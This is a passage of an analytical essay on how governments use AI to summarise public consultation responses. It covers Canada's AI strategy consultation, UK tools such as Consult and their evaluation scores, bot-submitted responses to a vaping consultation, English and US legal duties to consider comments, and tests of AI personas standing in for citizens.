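Readers can also see the disagreement recede in the government's own documents, without using embeddings. In ISED's report, the summary on trust mentions strong skepticism, and the next page describes people as "divided" between optimism about AI and skepticism about its risks. Six pages later, the conclusion reports "general consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance, supported by certification, audits and literacy programs. Scassa calls this "a rather convenient consensus" because it matches the direction she thinks the government was already taking. The conclusion does say that it does not give a detailed view of the consultation.

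ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, the web page that introduces the report, reduces the trust summary to three bullet points. They call for oversight, name risks such as bias and job losses, and recommend enforcing compliance and expanding AI literacy, but they omit the summary's skepticism. The page also states that 35 percent of participants came from information technology, without explaining that only 1,860 of the more than 11,000 participants had named a sector.

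The final step was ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). In his opening message, Solomon promises to pursue AI's opportunities while facing concerns about jobs, privacy and trust. He calls this "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted" and cites the consultation's more than 11,000 submissions. Many respondents probably did want something like this, but others rejected AI, and the strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using it from 12 to 60 percent by 2034.

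The message also refers to the respondents as "Canadians", much as the minister in the invented case presented 5,000 comments as the view of "the public". Elsewhere, the strategy cites survey figures showing that Canadians are split, with 34 percent thinking AI is good for society and 36 percent thinking it is harmful. The message would have been more accurate if it had said that respondents disagreed about whether to adopt AI widely and explained why the government had decided to do so. Critics could then have argued with that decision.

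In *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, the Canadian technology news site BetaKit tried to supply the numbers that the official report left out. It searched the responses for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 percent of entries and about harms in 34.6 percent. Keywords are a crude measure, because a person who writes "privacy" may be worried about it or may think existing laws protect it well enough. But the counts do show that harms came up about as often as benefits, which readers could not have learned from the official summary.

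ISED does not appear to have responded publicly to Mahajan's audit. When BetaKit asked the minister's office about BetaKit's own findings, a spokesperson pointed to the published summary and data and said the government was continuing to strengthen its engagement with underrepresented groups, but did not comment on how it had weighted the responses. Scassa notes in the department's favor that publishing the comments allowed critics to check the summary within weeks. Publication does not show whether officials gave the comments proper consideration.

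## Reports from public consultations that use AI

Canada's government published the comments along with its summaries, so outsiders could compare them. For many other consultations, the main evidence about the AI comes from the people who ran the process or built the software. Their accounts show what governments use and how officials describe the results. They are weaker evidence of quality because usually nobody analyzes the same comments without the software to see whether officials would have learned something different.

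### Fifty cases in 22 countries

In 2026 the OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, examined 50 uses of AI in citizen participation across 22 countries. According to the foundation's brief on the OECD study, 15 were sense-making tools, 9 were chatbots or other virtual assistants, and 8 were translation tools. The other six types, which include facilitation and moderation, had at most four cases each.

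The OECD found its cases through desk research and warns that the findings do not generalize to other uses of AI. It also notes that governments mostly use these tools in pilots or one-off projects. Projects that someone wanted to publicize are easier to find in published material, so the collection may make the tools look more successful than they usually are.

Cases did not need an evaluation to be included in the OECD's collection, and they differ widely in what was measured. The city of Cambridge, in the UK, used a tool called Insights to analyze residents' comments on design rules for its northern neighborhoods and to generate a report. The council's consultation team estimated that the tool saved about half the time it would have spent on written comments, but this does not show whether the report left people out. Finland's government was still testing AI on the records of its National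 Dialogues, a series of small facilitated discussions.

In a 2021 experiment, researchers in Madrid tested software on the city's participation platform. The software suggested proposals that matched a person's interests, grouped people with similar interests, and summarized the comments under each proposal. Participants had less trouble with information overload and interacted more, but the comment summaries needed further work.

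A collection like this can make even a controlled experiment look more impressive than it was. The OECD describes the Habermas Machine study as a UK virtual assembly of 5,734 people, but the assembly had 200 members. The larger figure is the number of participants in all the study's experiments.

After a French citizens' convention on end-of-life policy, the council that had adopted the tool Panoramic.AI let anyone ask questions about the proceedings in ordinary language. The answers refer to the convention's videos and written records, so a journalist who doubts an answer can check what the members said.

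The OECD adds that AI cannot solve one of the main problems with citizen participation, its weak connection to decisions. Cambridge's staff could use the hours they saved to answer residents or to do something else.

### How Consult finds themes

The UK government has published test results for Consult, a sense-making tool built by its Incubator for AI. DSIT's *Consult*, a description from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, divides the work into five steps:

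1. The software judges whether each written response agrees or disagrees with a question or proposal.
2. It generates topics from the responses and these judgments.
3. It removes duplicate topics and groups those with similar meanings.
4. It rewrites topics that imply agreement or disagreement, so that the final list is neutral.
5. It assigns topics from this list to the responses.

The fourth step makes topics easier to count but removes information. In the car charge consultation, "drivers can't afford this" and "the charge is affordable" might both go under "affordability". The minister could not tell from a count of 900 responses on affordability how many people thought the charge was affordable.

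Combining the topic with the judgment from the first step helps only partly, because that judgment is about the proposal, not the topic. A driver who supports the charge but finds it expensive would appear as agreeing and mentioning affordability. The minister could easily conclude that the driver thinks the price is fine, and someone would have to read the comment to learn what the driver meant.

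### What the agreement scores measure

Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. The tool later analyzed responses to a review of the water industry (Think Digital Partners, *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days*, 2025) and to a consultation on disability benefits and employment support (Incubator for AI, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025).

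| Consultation | Who checked the output | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | Expert reviewers | F1 score of 0.76 and nearly the same ranking of themes |
| Independent Water Commission, over 50,000 responses | Experts, for 22 hours | 83% agreement with analysts, compared with 55% between two human teams |
| Disability benefits and employment support, 87,738 responses to questions | 125 people | Consult was closer to the reviewers than they were to each other |

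The F1 score combines precision and recall, which here are the share of the tool's labels that the reviewers accepted (*P*) and the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool had found (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If Consult attaches 100 theme labels to a set of responses, and reviewers delete 24 and add 24 others, its precision, recall and F1 score are all 0.76. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an official account of the tool, calls this F1 score "good". It also reports that reviewers changed nothing for 60 percent of the Scottish responses, which means they changed something for the other 40 percent.

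The ranking of themes can stay almost the same despite these changes because errors cancel out. If Consult wrongly assigns 50 responses to a theme and misses 50 that belong there, the total is still correct. That total is good enough for an official who wants to know the most common concerns, but an official who wants to read every comment about a particular concern would miss 50 of them.

The reviewers also saw Consult's labels before deciding whether to change them. People who edit existing labels may accept ones they would not have chosen themselves, especially if they work quickly. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives a median review time of 23 seconds in the Scottish test. The F1 score might have been lower if the reviewers had started with blank forms.

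This design also weakens the finding that Consult was closer to the reviewers than they were to each other. If two people start with the same 100 labels from Consult and each changes ten, with no overlap, each agrees with Consult on 90 labels but with the other person on 80. Agreement with Consult is higher because both people started from its labels, and the same would happen if a person had supplied them.

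The strength of the water review's comparison depends on how the analysts worked. If they labeled the responses without seeing Consult's output, 83 percent agreement would be impressive beside the 55 percent between two human teams. If they corrected Consult's output, the two percentages measure different things. In either case, the 55 percent shows that manual analysis is not a reliable standard of truth. A minister who receives one human team's report might have received a noticeably different one from another team.

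A test of a separate tool avoided this problem. The UK's Department for Transport, which runs about 55 consultations a year, built its Consultation Analysis Tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool CAT evaluation* covers how well the tool generates and assigns themes. The department compared the tool's output with analyses that people had produced without seeing it, and also ran a live pilot in which reviewers could see and amend the output. The blind test is much closer to a real comparison group, and a difference between the two scores could suggest how far the tool influences its reviewers.

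### What agreement on themes leaves untested

Software can reach high overall agreement and still miss a minority's concern completely. Suppose that each of the 5,000 comments on the car charge has one correct theme, and that the software gets 4,800 right. It has no theme for night buses, so it files the 200 night-shift workers' comments under "cost". The F1 score across all comments is 0.96, far above Consult's 0.76. "Cost" probably keeps its place in the ranking, and the minister never hears about the night buses.

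A reviewer who read those 200 comments might notice the problem and add a theme, but one who only checked whether "cost" was a plausible label might not, since a worker without a bus may well complain about paying to drive. Scoring each theme, as well as the overall result, would help once the missing theme was on the list. To find missing themes, someone has to read a sample of comments without looking at the list.

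Reviewers can also read only a small share of the responses to a large consultation. Twenty-two hours divided among 50,000 responses comes to less than 1.6 seconds each. At the 23 seconds typical of the Scottish test, one person could review about 3,400 responses in that time, or 7 percent of them. A random sample of that size is enough to estimate the overall error rate well, but the errors in the other 93 percent would remain. Reports should therefore state how many responses people checked and how they chose them, since "human experts reviewed the output" could describe anything from a spot check to a full reading.

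None of these scores covers the text that officials write from the themes. A team could sort every comment correctly and still write a report that describes strong opposition as "some concerns". The scores also do not show whether the respondents resembled the public.

But officials have to use some method, and manual analysis is slow and inconsistent. Consult sorted the water responses in around two hours for £240. According to the official account, analyzing the UK government's roughly 500 consultations a year costs £20 million, or about £40,000 each. A department could use a small part of the savings to have people read every comment on the rarest themes. The published scores support using Consult to organize comments for readers, but not relying on its counts to show that nothing important is missing.

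### How officials described the results

DSIT's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025) reported "nearly identical results" from the Scottish test. That description fits the ranking of themes but not the labels on individual responses, many of which reviewers changed. The announcement also predicted that AI would save officials 75,000 days of analysis a year, although the tool was still being trialled.

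The department was more cautious in comments reported in PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025). It said Scottish officials had been "pleasantly surprised", but that Consult's accuracy and efficiency needed more evaluation before other departments adopted it. A minister quoted in the same article expected to be using Consult "very soon". Five months later, the government was promoting the tool's use in the water review, which fed into the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales.

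These statements are mostly claims about the tool's authority, not the authority of the public's opinions, but they can still affect how people treat a later report. When a minister says a summary came from a system that matches human experts, it is harder for a resident to object, even though the experts in the Scottish test checked themes, not the minister's conclusions.

### Polis in Finland

Polis, an open-source platform, collects votes, so it does not have to infer what people think from their comments as Consult does. Participants submit short statements, and others agree, disagree or pass. Software then groups people who voted alike and identifies statements that divide the groups or win support from all of them. A report can give the number of votes behind each claim, so readers do not have to trust a model's interpretation of the text.

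Sitra, a Finnish innovation organization, used Polis for a nationwide consultation in 2024 called "What do you think, Finland?" It adapted the platform to Finnish and made it easier to use. More than 18,000 people submitted statements or reacted to them, and the software mapped their opinions. The Bertelsmann brief on the OECD study describes this as mapping "public opinions".

The votes do not fully support that description. About one in 300 Finns took part, and participants selected themselves. Polis improves fidelity by recording people's own judgments on specific statements, but it does not correct for who chooses to take part.

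Participation totals can also hide how little most people contributed. The OECD describes Germany's 2024 Forum Against Fakes, a consultation on disinformation, as an example of digital participation in general. Nearly 424,000 people took part, but they made just over 3,300 proposals and comments, fewer than one for every 100 participants. They also cast more than 1.5 million votes, an average of between three and four each. An official who cited 424,000 participants as support for a recommendation would be counting many people who had only cast a few votes.

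The German organizers had a way to limit the selection problem. An assembly of 120 randomly chosen citizens drafted recommendations, the online participants commented on the drafts, and the assembly's final versions went to an online vote. The random sample and the volunteers could therefore check each other. If the two groups had disagreed, that would have told the organizers more than the number of people who took part online.

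### Automated responses to the vaping consultation

Polis and most online surveys treat each vote as coming from a person. In October 2023 the UK government opened a consultation on smoking and youth vaping. It received 118,756 responses, and the Department of Health and Social Care judged that bots had fraudulently submitted 90,835 of them, or 76 percent.

Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath investigated the responses in a *Tobacco Control* study, using the department's published reports and a freedom of information request. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes it as the first peer-reviewed study to document bot interference on this scale in an official health policy consultation. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, an earlier paper on the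 tobacco industry's arguments, had already mentioned around 90,000 suspected bots.

According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), all but two of the flagged responses answered only three questions, in a consultation that had 71. Over 99.9 percent of them opposed the restrictions. Maani and Gilmore calculated the result with and without the flagged responses. Their percentages imply roughly these numbers:

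| Responses counted | Support restrictions | Oppose restrictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 118,756 | 22,200 | 96,500 | 81.3% oppose |
| The 27,921 judged valid | 22,200 | 5,700 | 79.6% support |

A summary of the full set could have said "four in five respondents oppose restrictions on disposable vapes". That would have matched the data exactly but been badly wrong about what people thought. Tests that compare a summary with its input can't catch this error, because it is in the input. A coverage score would make the problem worse by rewarding a summary for representing 90,835 responses that may not have come from real people.

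The department excluded the flagged responses, and the restrictions became law. The UK government's official response, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation*, puts the total at "nearly 28,000 responses". Lynne Neagle, then a deputy minister in the Welsh government, gave the exact figure of 27,921, including 1,018 from Wales. The valid responses still came from people who chose to take part, so the 79.6 percent describes those respondents and not the British public.

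### How much depends on the filter

The department detected the bots partly because they were crude. It said that the data did not fit the path of someone completing the form by hand, and that responses were often duplicated and arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses. The bots left no written comments, so a language model summarizing only the written answers would have received nothing from them. Its summary might have contradicted the multiple-choice results.

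Press coverage has described the incident as an AI attack. Bot Mutiny attributes this description to *The Guardian* and notes that the study does not say what technology produced the responses. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes a *Mirror* report that also blames "AI robots". A simple script could have filled in the same three boxes 90,000 times without AI.

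Language models would make a similar campaign more dangerous because they could write thousands of different comments in the style of ordinary people. Sense-making software might then treat the campaign as the largest theme. Rules for proportional representation would also favor it. If 118,756 people really had responded and a list had room for ten statements, each group of 11,876 who agreed would be entitled to one. The flagged responses would get seven statements, and the 22,200 supporters of the restrictions would get one.

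Filtering carries the opposite risk of removing responses from real people. Maani and Gilmore could not verify the department's classification because the department, citing legal exemptions, refused to release data about how the responses arrived. It gave them a summary table and a file of the answers instead. Some campaigns let supporters submit a ready-made response with one click, and those responses might also look automated. If more than about 16,500 of the flagged responses (18 percent) had come from real people, opponents of the restrictions would have been the majority. The details the department disclosed make this seem unlikely, but the reported balance of opinion depends on a judgment that outsiders cannot check.

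Coordinated responses from real people can make up most of the responses to a consultation. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns. People who sign a campaign's letter have approved its words, so officials have no reason to discard their views. But a raw total mainly shows which side organized better. A summary can report campaign responses separately and describe each argument fully, however many people repeated it.

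A health department spokesperson said the department's controls "worked effectively in this case". Maani is concerned about campaigns that go undetected, because a successful one would look like ordinary public opinion. According to the study, smaller public bodies may lack the capacity to screen responses. Of the OECD's 50 cases, 15 involved tools for making sense of submissions, and at most four involved moderation tools, the category that includes software for detecting AI-generated submissions.

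Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told *The Guardian* that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. An identity check on the car charge consultation might stop a script but also discourage a night-shift worker who fears that her employer will learn of her complaint. The ministry could instead leave the form open, publish results with and without suspected bot responses, and let an independent auditor inspect a sample of the excluded responses in confidence. It could also put the same question to a random sample of residents, whose answers automated submissions could not affect.

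## Legal duties and procedural checks on a summary

Once officials have decided which responses are genuine, they must still consider them, which is usually a legal duty in England and the United States. The duty depends more on the points people raise than on how many people raise them. A minister who relies on an AI summary can therefore act unlawfully even if the summary reports the balance of opinion perfectly.

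### The Gunning principles

English courts judge consultations by four rules that the barrister Stephen Sedley proposed in a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. They are called the Gunning principles, after the case:

1. Officials must consult while their proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. They must give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently.
3. They must allow adequate time.
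4. They must conscientiously take the responses into account when they finalize the proposals.

The UK Supreme Court endorsed these principles in 2014. They apply even when an authority consults voluntarily, but they don't cover every request for views. HSF Kramer's *Consultation or general information gathering* (2024) describes a case that fell outside them because the government was only collecting information for possible future proposals. Goudie's *Consultation* (2025) quotes a High Court judge explaining that people need a specific proposal to focus on. The principles might therefore not apply to a consultation as open-ended as Canada's on AI if a government held it in England.

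Conscientious consideration, the last of the four principles, matters most for summaries. In *Transport Action Network Limited v Secretary of State for Transport*, the High Court judge Lieven (2025) quoted an earlier ruling on what it involves. Ministers must take account of the majority's view but need not adopt it. They need not consider every detail, but they must know enough to consider everything the law requires. A claimant who argues that ministers ignored a point must show that no reasonable decision-maker would have ignored it.

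Claimants who argue that the whole consultation process was unfair must show that something went "clearly and radically wrong". Local Government Lawyer reports that, in one council's case, the court thought parts of the consultation could have been better but that it was clearly not bad enough to meet this test.

### Ministers who rely on a summary

Ministers are allowed to read a summary instead of the responses. English judges often cite *Peko-Wallsend*, a 1986 Australian case about Aboriginal land claims, which accepted that a department can condense material for its minister. But the summary must include the "salient facts", meaning facts so important that nobody could properly consider the matter without them. If the department leaves one out, the minister's "ignorance of the facts does not protect the decision".

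The Department of Health later argued in an English case that a minister could take a decision without knowing the facts as long as the officials advising on it knew them. Sedley, by then an appeal judge, rejected this as "the law according to Sir Humphrey Appleby", a reference to the scheming civil servant in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. AI summaries could make the problem worse, because if software condenses 5,000 comments and nobody reads the originals, even the officials may not know the facts.

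In 2018, a court applied these rules to the planned closure of Wimbledon police station. The local Liberal Democrats had argued that the decision should wait until someone had evaluated new technology. The summary of responses left out this argument, and the court found no evidence that London's deputy mayor for policing had considered it. The judges called the failure to consider this one submission a "clear error of law".

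A case about shale gas shows how easily evidence can be lost even when no AI is involved. The campaign group Talk Fracking told the government that its policy relied on outdated estimates of emissions, and linked to a supporting report in a footnote. An official who copied the response into SurveyMonkey left out the footnote. Ministers then received a summary of 975 responses. It mentioned objections on environmental and climate grounds but included none of the scientific argument.

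In *Stephenson v Secretary of State for Housing and Communities and Local Government*, the judge ruled the consultation unlawful (Dove, 2019). The housing secretary later told Parliament that the court had quashed the policy paragraph (Brokenshire, 2019). The main problem was that the government had invited comments on a policy it had no intention of changing. The case is therefore better support for the narrower point that officials can't ask for evidence on a question and then treat it as irrelevant. It only weakly supports the broader idea that a copying error alone makes a decision unlawful.

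### One comment in 5,000

Suppose one of the 5,000 comments on the car charge comes from a bridge engineer who supports it. She warns that trucks avoiding the charge will use an old river bridge, and attaches calculations showing that the bridge can't carry them. If she is right, the scheme can't go ahead as designed. The software records her as a supporter and files her comment under "traffic", and the six-sentence summary doesn't mention the bridge.

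The summary meets any proportional standard. The engineer is one of 5,000 respondents, or 0.02 percent. The rules for proportional representation would guarantee a sentence only to groups of at least 834 people, and would guarantee one to a single person only if the list had 5,000 entries. Software that misclassified only the engineer's comment would be 99.98 percent accurate.

An English court would ask whether any reasonable minister would have approved the scheme without considering the bridge, and the answer is almost certainly no. The minister could lawfully read the calculations, get a second opinion and reject them, but could not lawfully approve the charge without knowing about them. The support of 3,500 people for the charge doesn't change this, because it has no bearing on the bridge's strength.

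The night-shift workers have a weaker legal claim, although there are 200 of them. Their problem is serious but doesn't defeat the scheme, and a court might accept a summary that mentioned hardship for people without public transport. The Consultation Institute, which sells training on consultations, states in *AI in consultation analysis* that conscientious consideration has not taken place if an AI tool "has mischaracterised or omitted what consultees said". This is right for cases like the engineer's, but it goes too far as a general rule because every summary omits something.

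Officials must also take reasonable steps to find relevant information, but courts mostly let them decide how far to look. A minister who knew that the software often dropped rare points would probably find it harder to defend not ordering a check.

### The American duty to answer comments

The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires US federal agencies to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), the agency must then consider the public's feedback and respond to significant comments in the final rule. If a federal agency were setting the car charge, it would have to answer the engineer, because the rule might have to change if she was right. She could look in the final rule for a reply and challenge the agency if she found none. An English minister with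 thousands of responses doesn't have to publish such detailed reasons, so an omitted point is harder to spot.

But an agency can now produce a reply without anyone thinking about the comment. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida imagines a housing agency that uses AI to analyze comments and draft answers, and has a person review each draft. The agency might answer more comments in more detail than before without anyone reading the best ones in full. It could also instruct the model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". The engineer might then get a fluent explanation of why the bridge is not a concern from software told to reach that conclusion.

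Human officials can be closed-minded too, and critics argue that agencies often commit to a rule before anyone comments on it. Aida replies that officials who must write out a defense sometimes discover that they don't believe it. This is plausible, but Aida acknowledges that the evidence on how much agencies ignore comments is unclear.

Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. Sorting comments this way would hide the engineer among the supporters. According to National Law Review, the Environmental Protection Agency has listed a tool, not yet in use at the time, that looks for "substantive material" in comments. If it works, that tool would come closer to what the law requires.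 Chemnick (2025) reports in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* that the agency has also said it may use AI to help it respond to comments.

No court in either country appears to have ruled on an AI summary of public comments. One obstacle is that commenters may not know when an agency has used one. The advocacy group Student Defense asked the US Education Department in July 2025 whether it used AI to analyze comments, got no answer, and sued for the records. Aida proposes that agencies disclose their use of AI and perhaps the models and prompts. Disclosing the prompt would have exposed the instruction to reject all criticism, but a neutral prompt can still produce a summary that omits the bridge.

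### Source links and review by participants

Judges can intervene only after the damage is done, so a ministry needs ways to find the engineer's comment before the minister decides.

If every sentence in a summary links to the comments behind it, readers can catch claims that the comments don't support. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* includes this kind of traceability among its standards for governments that use AI to listen to the public. VoicesView and Panoramic.AI show that developers can build it, but not that readers follow the links. The links also can't reveal omissions, because a concern that the summary leaves out has no sentence to link from.

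Links in the other direction would let the engineer look up her own comment and see that the software had filed it under "traffic". *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recommends giving participants this kind of information about how their comments were handled. Weinberg adds that audits after a deliberation "remain underdeveloped", so there is little evidence about how many errors they would catch.

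Weinberg also recommends returning drafts to participants for correction before decision-makers see them. This check is the most likely to restore the engineer's comment, because she knows what she wrote and why it matters. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes software from the Dutch company Dembrane that analyzes small-group conversations while people are still in the room, so that they can correct the analysis. The company claims almost 3,000 projects in two years, which suggests the method is practical but doesn't show that the corrected summaries are more accurate.

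The Habermas Machine's critique phase provides better evidence that feedback helps, but its groups had only about five members. If the ministry sent a six-sentence summary to 5,000 people, nearly all could complain that something they wrote was missing. The ministry could more usefully ask whether the summary leaves out a fact that could change the decision. Even then, it would hear only from commenters who had time to reply, and not from residents who never commented.

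### Lists of dissent and planted comments

A published list of dissenting positions makes it harder for officials to announce a consensus that doesn't exist, as the conclusion of Canada's report arguably did. Geist's informal test on Canada's expert reports suggests that models can help write such a list.

The list of dissenting views would still omit the engineer's point about the bridge, because the engineer supports the charge. The ministry would need a separate list of factual claims that would defeat the proposal if true, however few people made them. Software could draft this list too, but it might omit the same comments it dropped from the summary.

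The ministry can measure how often that happens by adding planted comments to real ones and checking the output, as with the test comments about night buses. But each run should include only one planted comment, with a different invented flaw each time, because a six-sentence summary has no room for 30 fatal flaws. The ministry must also work on a copy of the real data so that it doesn't add fake responses to its own consultation.

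If the software catches all 30 planted flaws, the ministry can be 95 percent confident only that it misses fewer than about one in ten. Showing that the miss rate is below one in 100 takes about 300 planted flaws without a miss. The test will overstate the software's accuracy if officials write clearer comments than the public does. A good score shows only that the software usually catches comments like the planted ones, not that it caught every real comment that mattered.

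Weinberg calls for independent tests of whether AI tools preserve rare and dissenting views as well as people do, and would bar from public use any tool that fails. The standard is sensible, but studies of consultations have not yet shown how well a tool's performance on planted comments predicts its performance on real ones.

### Reading a random sample

Officials can also read a random sample of the comments without seeing the software's themes. This can reveal common errors and missing topics, and reviewers in the Scottish test of Consult did correct many of its labels. But a random sample is a poor way to find a single comment:

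| Comments read, out of 5,000 | Time at five minutes each | Chance of including a night-bus comment | Chance of including the engineer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 hours | 98% | 2% |
| 500 | 42 hours | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 2,500 | 208 hours | Over 99.9% | 50% |

Reading 100 comments is therefore a very efficient way to find the night-shift workers but almost useless for finding the engineer. Officials could improve their chances of finding the engineer by also reading every comment that contains a calculation, an attachment or a link, as Talk Fracking's did. A coverage audit could suggest other comments to read.

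Using more models does not replace reading the responses. The UK Department for Transport's tool uses several language models to classify each response and accepts a theme only if most of them assign it, Computer Weekly reports. This should reduce random mistakes, but if the models' shared list has no theme for the bridge, they can all assign "traffic" instead. Staff review the themes, so they have a chance to notice the gap.

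### A route of appeal

An appeal can correct any kind of error, but only if someone notices it. English law doesn't require authorities to publish every submission, so the engineer might read the six sentences and assume officials had checked her calculations and found them wrong. In the shale gas case, a civil servant's witness statement explained what had happened to the missing footnote.

Since February 2026, people in the UK have had the right to contest significant decisions that software alone makes about them using personal data, and to have a person intervene. Huq explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that these safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. The minister decides on the car charge, so the engineer couldn't rely on these safeguards.

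She could still ask a court to review the decision. The police station and shale gas cases show that this can work, but it is slow. The government had published the shale gas paragraph ten months before Brokenshire announced that the court had quashed it. It would be cheaper to let an official outside the team that wrote the summary send a neglected comment straight to the minister before the decision. The official would need access to all the comments, and enough time to deal with campaigns that use appeals to repeat their arguments.

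### Who would carry out the checks

Weinberg doubts that public institutions can do much of this yet. Many lack the technical staff to evaluate the tools they buy, and their contracts often contain accountability terms they can't enforce. Weinberg writes that institutions routinely waive their rights to audit the software or exercise them poorly, and that no international standard exists for AI tools used in democratic deliberation. The article gives no figures for how common these problems are, so these claims rest on Weinberg's informed judgment. Weinberg recommends that institutions hire specialists and make contract renewal depend on a real audit.

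A ministry can start without them, since any official can read 100 comments or send a draft to the people who wrote in. But to plant comments, the ministry needs permission to run its own tests on the software, and it has the most power to insist on that before it signs the contract.

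## Tests of AI agents that stand in for individual citizens

Every check on a summary starts with a written comment, but 995,000 of the city's adults wrote nothing about the car charge. Stand-ins could answer for them. Developers can build a stand-in from demographic facts such as age and region, or from a person's own answers in an interview or survey. They can also build an agent that its owner instructs and corrects. Tests show that stand-ins built from a person's own answers predict much better than those built from demographic facts. Researchers have barely tested whether agents that take instructions represent their owners accurately.

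### Personas built from demographic facts

A demographic persona is a prompt that tells a language model to answer as, say, a 62-year-old woman from Busan who finished high school. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, put eight policy questions from two South Korean national surveys to 640 personas. Each question offered two positions. These are five of the results for GPT-6-sol, the main model in the study:

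| Position | Personas in favor | Survey respondents in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection before growth | 90% | 68% |
| Stronger penalties for polluters before voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% |
| Renewable energy before recycling technology | 12% | 51% |
| Flexible work before higher parental-leave pay | 100% | 61% |
| Tax benefits for families before cash support | 11% | 56% |

Across all eight questions, the personas were off by an average of 31 percentage points. Guessing an even split every time would have produced an average error of only 9 points. The South Korean survey respondents had ranked longer lists of options, which the researchers converted into two-way splits. Giving the personas the original questionnaire did not eliminate the error. Six models had average errors of 23 to 31 points. Adding a detailed life story to each persona made almost no difference.

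The personas did not reliably show which groups held which views. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with ten ties. They also understated differences within groups. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people.

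Predictions from demographic facts improve when developers also train the model on other people's answers. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) took this approach in a Brazilian experiment, as did a later doctoral thesis by one of the researchers. "Augmented democracy" is the idea that software agents could let citizens express preferences on individual policies instead of choosing between parties. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programs of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro.

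Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reports that six models trained on half the participants predicted the other half's choices between pairs of proposals from traits such as age, education and political leaning. The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.7 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat the study's main benchmark, a "bundle rule" which assumes that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models were also right 65 to 77 percent of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule cannot be applied.

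This is good evidence that people's policy preferences don't simply follow party lines, but the bundle rule is easy to beat. A model could do so by learning which proposals nearly everyone liked, so a stricter test would compare the models with a rule that always picks the more popular proposal. The group's overall ranking of proposals was about 95 percent reliable, but that doesn't measure how often individuals would repeat their own choices, so it is hard to say how close 77 percent comes to the best possible score.

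All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and college graduates better than everyone else, even after the researchers balanced the training data. Some models' answers also depended on the order of the two proposals, and in some cases were consistent less than 70 percent of the time.

The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted from a very small sample. The choices of 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in how popular the proposals were with all 267. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75 percent. With a sample of 25 percent, the gain fell to between 7 and 10 percentage points. The whole group was the 267 volunteers, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would estimate the views of Brazilians in general.

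### Agents built from a person's own answers

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built AI agents to stand in for 1,052 US adults chosen to resemble the population. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, and participants then completed surveys and experiments. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used this material to predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict. Two weeks later, participants answered the same questions again.

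| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, using a model trained on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts were hardly more useful than guessing the most common answer. Combining the interview with survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and how consistently people repeated their own answers. This is a success, and it may not require a full two-hour interview. When the researchers removed 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points.

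Earlier results from this research produced a widely quoted figure of 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure was the agents' accuracy divided by people's own consistency when retested, not the share of answers the agents got right. On that scale, the latest interview agents score 87 percent, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75 percent.

Richer information also made accuracy more equal between most groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups fell from 7.9 points with demographic facts to 5.2 points with interviews and surveys combined, which matches the gap in how consistently people in those groups answered. Gaps by education and income also narrowed, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

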